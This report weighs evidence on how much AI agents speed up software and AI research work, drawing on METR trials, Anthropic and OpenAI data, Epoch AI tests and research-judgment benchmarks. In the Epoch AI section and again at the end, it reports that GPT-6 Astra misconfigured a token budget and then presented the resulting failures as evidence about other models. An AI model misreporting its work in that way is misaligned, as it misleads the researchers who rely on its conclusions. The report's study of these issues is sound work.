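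A trial can miss almost any saving if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Other developers declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Time measurements had also become unreliable, because some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was running. A developer who supervises two agents for two hours and finishes two tasks might record two hours for each, although each took only one hour of their time.

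METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further than the raw figures and says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That conclusion depends partly on interviews and on the likely direction of the bias. A developer who refuses paid work without AI clearly values AI, but the developers in the first trial also valued it even though it slowed them down. METR decided to redesign the experiment and look for other kinds of evidence.

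### A tenfold speed-up on half a job

Another way to measure the speedup is to read records of people's sessions with an agent and estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without the agent. METR (2026) tried this with seven of its own technical staff and estimated that in January 2026 Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher who ran the study considers this a rough upper limit and thinks the staff's overall productivity rose by much less.

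Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a programmer spends half of a project writing code and half talking to users, choosing a design and reviewing other people's work. An agent makes the coding ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest. The project now takes half of the original time plus a twentieth, so the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.05} \approx 1.8$$

The programmer saves 45% of the time. In general, if AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the speed-up is

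$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

When $p$ is a half, the overall speed-up can't exceed 2, even if the coding takes no time. Speeding up the coding a hundredfold instead of tenfold raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 1.98. Extending the tenfold speed-up from 50% of the job to 80% raises it to 3.6, so an agent that can help with more kinds of work increases the overall speed-up much more here than a faster one does.

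The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. When coding takes less effort, they also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. An agent can save a huge amount of time on such a program even if the program has very little value.

### What workers report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about value as well as speed because the two can differ. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but may not matter much to the project.

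The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median increase in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three questions METR used. METR asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need as a replacement, and about the fraction of the value. METR designed the first and third questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed considerably.

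METR thinks gains of this size are possible but has several reasons to suspect that the reported figures are too high. Developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who knew this, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

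The sample probably favours enthusiasts as well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. In retrospect, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the results don't contradict each other, but the survey can't show who judged correctly.

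### The same task with two models

For its next experiment, METR chose the task itself, which prevented participants from withholding work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot in which everyone had to make the same fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

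People with Fable 5 reached in about 4.4 hours what people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is a speed-up of 1.8. (It is a coincidence that this matches the example above.)

The pilot compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure how much either model speeds people up compared with working by hand. The result is consistent with Fable 5 making people 3.6 times as fast as working by hand, if Opus 4.6 doubles their speed, or 1.8 times as fast, if Opus 4.6 doesn't help at all.

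The task also suits agents well, as did the speedrun on which METR tested Mythos 5.2, because they can measure the effect of every change. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. One task is also too few to show how the two models compare in research generally. The design is still a clear improvement on that of the second trial, and METR could repeat it with other tasks or add a group that works without AI.

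### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A US export control directive inadvertently allowed an independent comparison of models in real work. It cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the model became available, until 1 July. Most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users on GitHub, along with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

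The analysis compares how much the two groups changed over the same days. If $F$ is the share of pull requests merged within a week among Fable 5 users and $C$ is the share in the comparison group, the estimated effect is

$$(F_{\text{with access}} - F_{\text{suspended}}) - (C_{\text{with access}} - C_{\text{suspended}})$$

The second bracket removes changes that affected everybody, such as a holiday. Hua's full model also adjusts for lasting differences between developers.

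Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, but the interval, from −1.4 to +4.3, includes zero. The rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) after five other upgrades of Claude models in 2026.

The merge rate had little room to improve, however. Before Fable 5 came out, the people who later used it were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in Hua's data therefore mostly shows that the pull request's author was satisfied, unlike a verdict from METR's maintainers.

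The number of merged pull requests has no such ceiling. Developers who moved to a new model merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9 to +10.2%. This is better evidence against a large immediate jump in output. But pull requests vary in size, so developers may have used the better model for larger or harder changes. They may also have finished the same work sooner and stopped. Becker and colleagues fixed their tasks in advance to avoid these problems.

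Hua's result and METR's pilot are therefore compatible. The pilot used an older model for comparison and a task on which people could keep improving their score. Neither study shows how much people gain from having an agent at all.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

AI companies have better data on their own staff, but they have an interest in how the results look. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median respondent reported four times as much output with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally well off if it gave up AI and every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February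 risk report, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much more research this represents, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half.

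If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, output could at most double, as in the formula above. There would then be no point in writing more than twice as much code. Anthropic's staff write eight times as much, so either the extra code can partly make up for other work or much of it has little value. A standard economic model that allows for some substitution gives

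$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

times the research output. The estimate barely changes when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work.

The estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI, and Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many. If the same applies at Anthropic, the increase in code after adjusting for this is about 4.4-fold, and research output only about doubles. Researchers may also be writing programs that they hardly need and would never have written by hand. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 times, and notes that others at METR disagree.

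The pace of AI progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments as well as on their output. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that progress might grow as researchers' speed to the power 0.55. If so, making researchers 2.5 times as fast would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

METR staff examined that pace directly during 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

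The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, exaggerating its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

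Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This agrees with the figure derived from Kwa's estimate, but both depend on rough guesses, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

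The index also leaves out the kind of judgment that METR tested separately, such as deciding what to research.

Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The case for a steady acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released, which outsiders can't test. METR lists the kinds of important evidence that Anthropic redacted, but readers can't judge whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

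Anthropic's safety policy treats a large acceleration of its research as a warning sign, so small differences in how the company describes the speedup matter. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

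METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Whether such bottlenecks exist is the most important question about the future, because the parts of research that AI can't yet help with limit the overall speed-up. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

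## Real tasks at Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google

In late 2026, Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google published results on work from inside their own organisations. Employers can't limit their work to tasks that a program can score, as benchmark designers can.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave agents tasks from his own job and proposed repeating the test as models improved. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. In October 2026 Epoch AI tried again with six models and 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects.

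Epoch AI gave each model about as much context as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. The model had one attempt at each task, without help. Epoch AI then scored the result against a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work has to meet.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to an AI model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. If an employee had submitted work of this quality, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for changes every time.

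A model that scores 65% on a rubric can still be far from producing acceptable work. Suppose an acceptable report must meet ten requirements, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. It would meet all ten about 1% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it would need about a 93% chance of meeting each one. Rubric scores can therefore rise for a long time before a model can take over any task, and it may then take over several quickly.

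The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into experiments that could be run. In a pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented these failures as important evidence about the models' abilities. On a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still put too much information in its chart, while a human designer drew a simple one.

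*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further test of six models on real Epoch AI tasks. The two models in the title have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

That result partly reflects which tasks are in the test. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task before the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI continues to remove tasks that models can do, models could keep failing the test while taking over more of the work.

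### How often OpenAI's agents finish researchers' tasks

OpenAI's data come from the tasks its researchers give to coding agents every day. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes how the company estimates success.

1. A researcher gives an agent a task as part of ordinary work.
2. A second AI agent, acting as a classifier, looks for evidence of how the task turned out. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.
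3. OpenAI groups the remaining tasks by how long a person would probably need for them.
4. For each group, it calculates how often the agents succeeded and how often a person had to intervene.

Leaving out the uncertain cases would make the agents look better than they are if failures are harder to confirm than successes. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the tasks are more varied than the word suggests.

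In November, OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so these figures don't isolate the improvement in the models. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also have learned which tasks agents handle well, which would exaggerate it.

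Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the 25% as a 75% failure rate, but the 25% excludes tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, agents and researchers together would have completed over 70% of tasks of this length, twice the unaided rate.

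In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 35% unaided success rate on tasks of less than a day only because the definition allows human direction and doesn't require reliable success. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning accounts for a tiny share of the tokens that agents there write.

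OpenAI's researchers are also using far more inference compute. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents used over $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, the daily figure was $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median October figure would come to $600,000. OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to more activity, more expensive models and changes in the harness. Some of the rise in success may therefore come from spending more on each task.

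Some evidence suggests that the agents are useful despite their failure rate. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests in one of their main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours because so few people came. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. Taken literally, this answer means that six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. But the question was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about how much AI helped them.

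### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Agents finish fewer than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, yet METR's chart shows them completing tasks that take people days. Naam thinks forecasts based on the chart are badly wrong, and supports this by comparing two task lengths.

1. The first is the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time on a company's own work. Dividing Naam's published figures gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.
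2. The second is the 80% time horizon that METR's tests would be expected to show for a matching model. Naam estimates it from the model's ECI score.
3. Dividing the second length by the first gives a ratio of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Naam takes Google's data from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which is Google's own overview of how it designed and evaluated the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card as updated on 13 October.

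Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. The check assumes that all tasks in a group have the same length, in the middle of the group's range, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. METR's curve is then drawn through the two points. In October the odds of unaided success were 0.85 to 1 for the shorter tasks and 0.54 to 1 for the longer ones, so doubling a task's length multiplied the odds by 0.63. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches 3.4 doublings below 2.8 hours, at about 16 minutes. The same calculation for the other rates gives this table.

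| Unaided success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

So Naam's figure of 12 minutes is plausible, but the 80% length is sensitive to small changes in the success rates because it is much shorter than the tasks in either group. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% length would be 28 minutes, while the 50% length would change by only about 8 minutes.

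Naam's second claim, that progress on real work is much slower than forecasts predict, rests on the 80% horizon at OpenAI between June and October. In the table, too, the 80% length grew by only about 30% in seven months, but the 50% length grew 2.6-fold. It would have grown 3.8-fold at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, so measured by the 50% length, progress at OpenAI was slower than on METR's tasks but still fast.

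### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three objections that affect different parts of the calculation: ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some real tasks may be impossible.

The objection about ECI concerns the benchmark side of the ratio, which is estimated from other tests rather than measured directly. That estimate, 26.7 hours, looks too high. METR's latest results suggest that recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, or 40 hours, and METR normally states horizons at 50% success. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If recent models have a similar gap, a 40-hour horizon at 50% implies one of about 7 hours at 80%. That is about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's ratio of 33 and far below 133.

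If Anthropic's models are far ahead, the larger ratios are misleading, because they compare the best horizon of any model with the work of OpenAI's agents. But such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's results with models of matching ability. Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on its own work, so outsiders can't tell how its agents would do. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that doesn't show how long a task its agents can complete.

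Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to fix a fault in a system it can't access. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If the odds fall with task length as they did in October, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed on all the others to reach 80%. For an employer these are still failures, but they don't mean that the agent is less capable than it appears in METR's tests.

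The two measures also define success differently. When maintainers judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's work, its 50% horizon was only about a sixth as long as the horizon measured with tests. If OpenAI's classifier is as strict as the maintainers were, a similar adjustment would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about five. OpenAI's unaided rate is also strict because a researcher may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded anyway, whereas METR allows no interruptions.

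METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, or estimates how long they would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, they will be shorter for the same task. A task that METR counts as an hour might take an OpenAI employee 15 minutes, which alone would account for a factor of four.

These differences could together explain most or all of the gap, but nobody has measured them on the same set of tasks. A direct test would give OpenAI's real tasks to METR's timed professionals, or have OpenAI's researchers judge agents' work on METR's tasks. Even if the differences explain the whole gap, Naam is right that a model with a horizon of several hours on METR's tasks may reliably finish only short jobs without help at a company. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that the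 relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure".

An 80% success rate isn't always necessary, though. Suppose a task would take a researcher $h$ hours, an agent succeeds with probability $q$, and the researcher spends $r$ hours giving instructions and checking the result. If the researcher has to do the whole task after a failure, the expected time is

$$r + (1-q)h$$

which is less than $h$ whenever $r < qh$. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, using the agent saves time if instructions and checking take less than 83 minutes. For a six-hour task at 35%, the limit is just over two hours. Many of OpenAI's researchers can probably check a result faster than that, especially when they can run the code. A research report with a few errors scattered through it may take much longer to check, which helps to explain why Epoch AI has automated a chart but not its reports.

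### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

In Epoch AI's test, models did worst when they had to decide what was worth doing. Two other tests of this kind of judgment, both from 2026, had nearly opposite results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in coding skill did not affect the comparison. The test measured how efficiently each model used compute for its experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

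In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, chance often moves a score by five points and occasionally by ten. The original 60% is therefore only weak evidence that the best model could do better than guessing, and the lower November scores don't prove that newer models have become worse. But the gap between the models and the human estimate of 77% is too large to attribute to chance. General progress in the models has not raised their scores on this test.

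Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. In *TasteVal*, a model that chooses a poor experiment sees a disappointing result and can choose a better experiment next. It needs good judgment over a series of decisions, and each mistake wastes only some compute. In *TASTE*, the model chooses once between two plans without seeing results from either. It can't run anything to improve its answer, and more reasoning may only produce better arguments for the wrong choice.

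The tests also define good judgment differently. In *TasteVal*, an experiment is useful if it helps to solve the task, while in *TASTE*, a good answer is one that agrees with experts, who may be considering whether a problem matters, whether others are already working on it and whether a result would convince anyone. People agree with the labels only about three quarters of the time, so a model that disagrees with a label could occasionally be right. Funding both proposals in each pair and comparing the results a year later would be a fairer test of the proposals, but it would be slow and expensive.

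The two results may also concern different parts of the same job. *TasteVal* starts after somebody has chosen a research question, and *TASTE* is about choosing one. At OpenAI, agents already run experiments and analyse results, while people choose the questions. Models also did badly on METR's test of designing new evaluations, which was closer to *TASTE*.

Feedback helps only if the model interprets it correctly. In Epoch AI's trial, the results showed that 22% of GPT-6 Astra's runs had returned no answer, so it should have checked the token budget. Its false conclusion about the models it was testing would have misled a researcher who relied on it.
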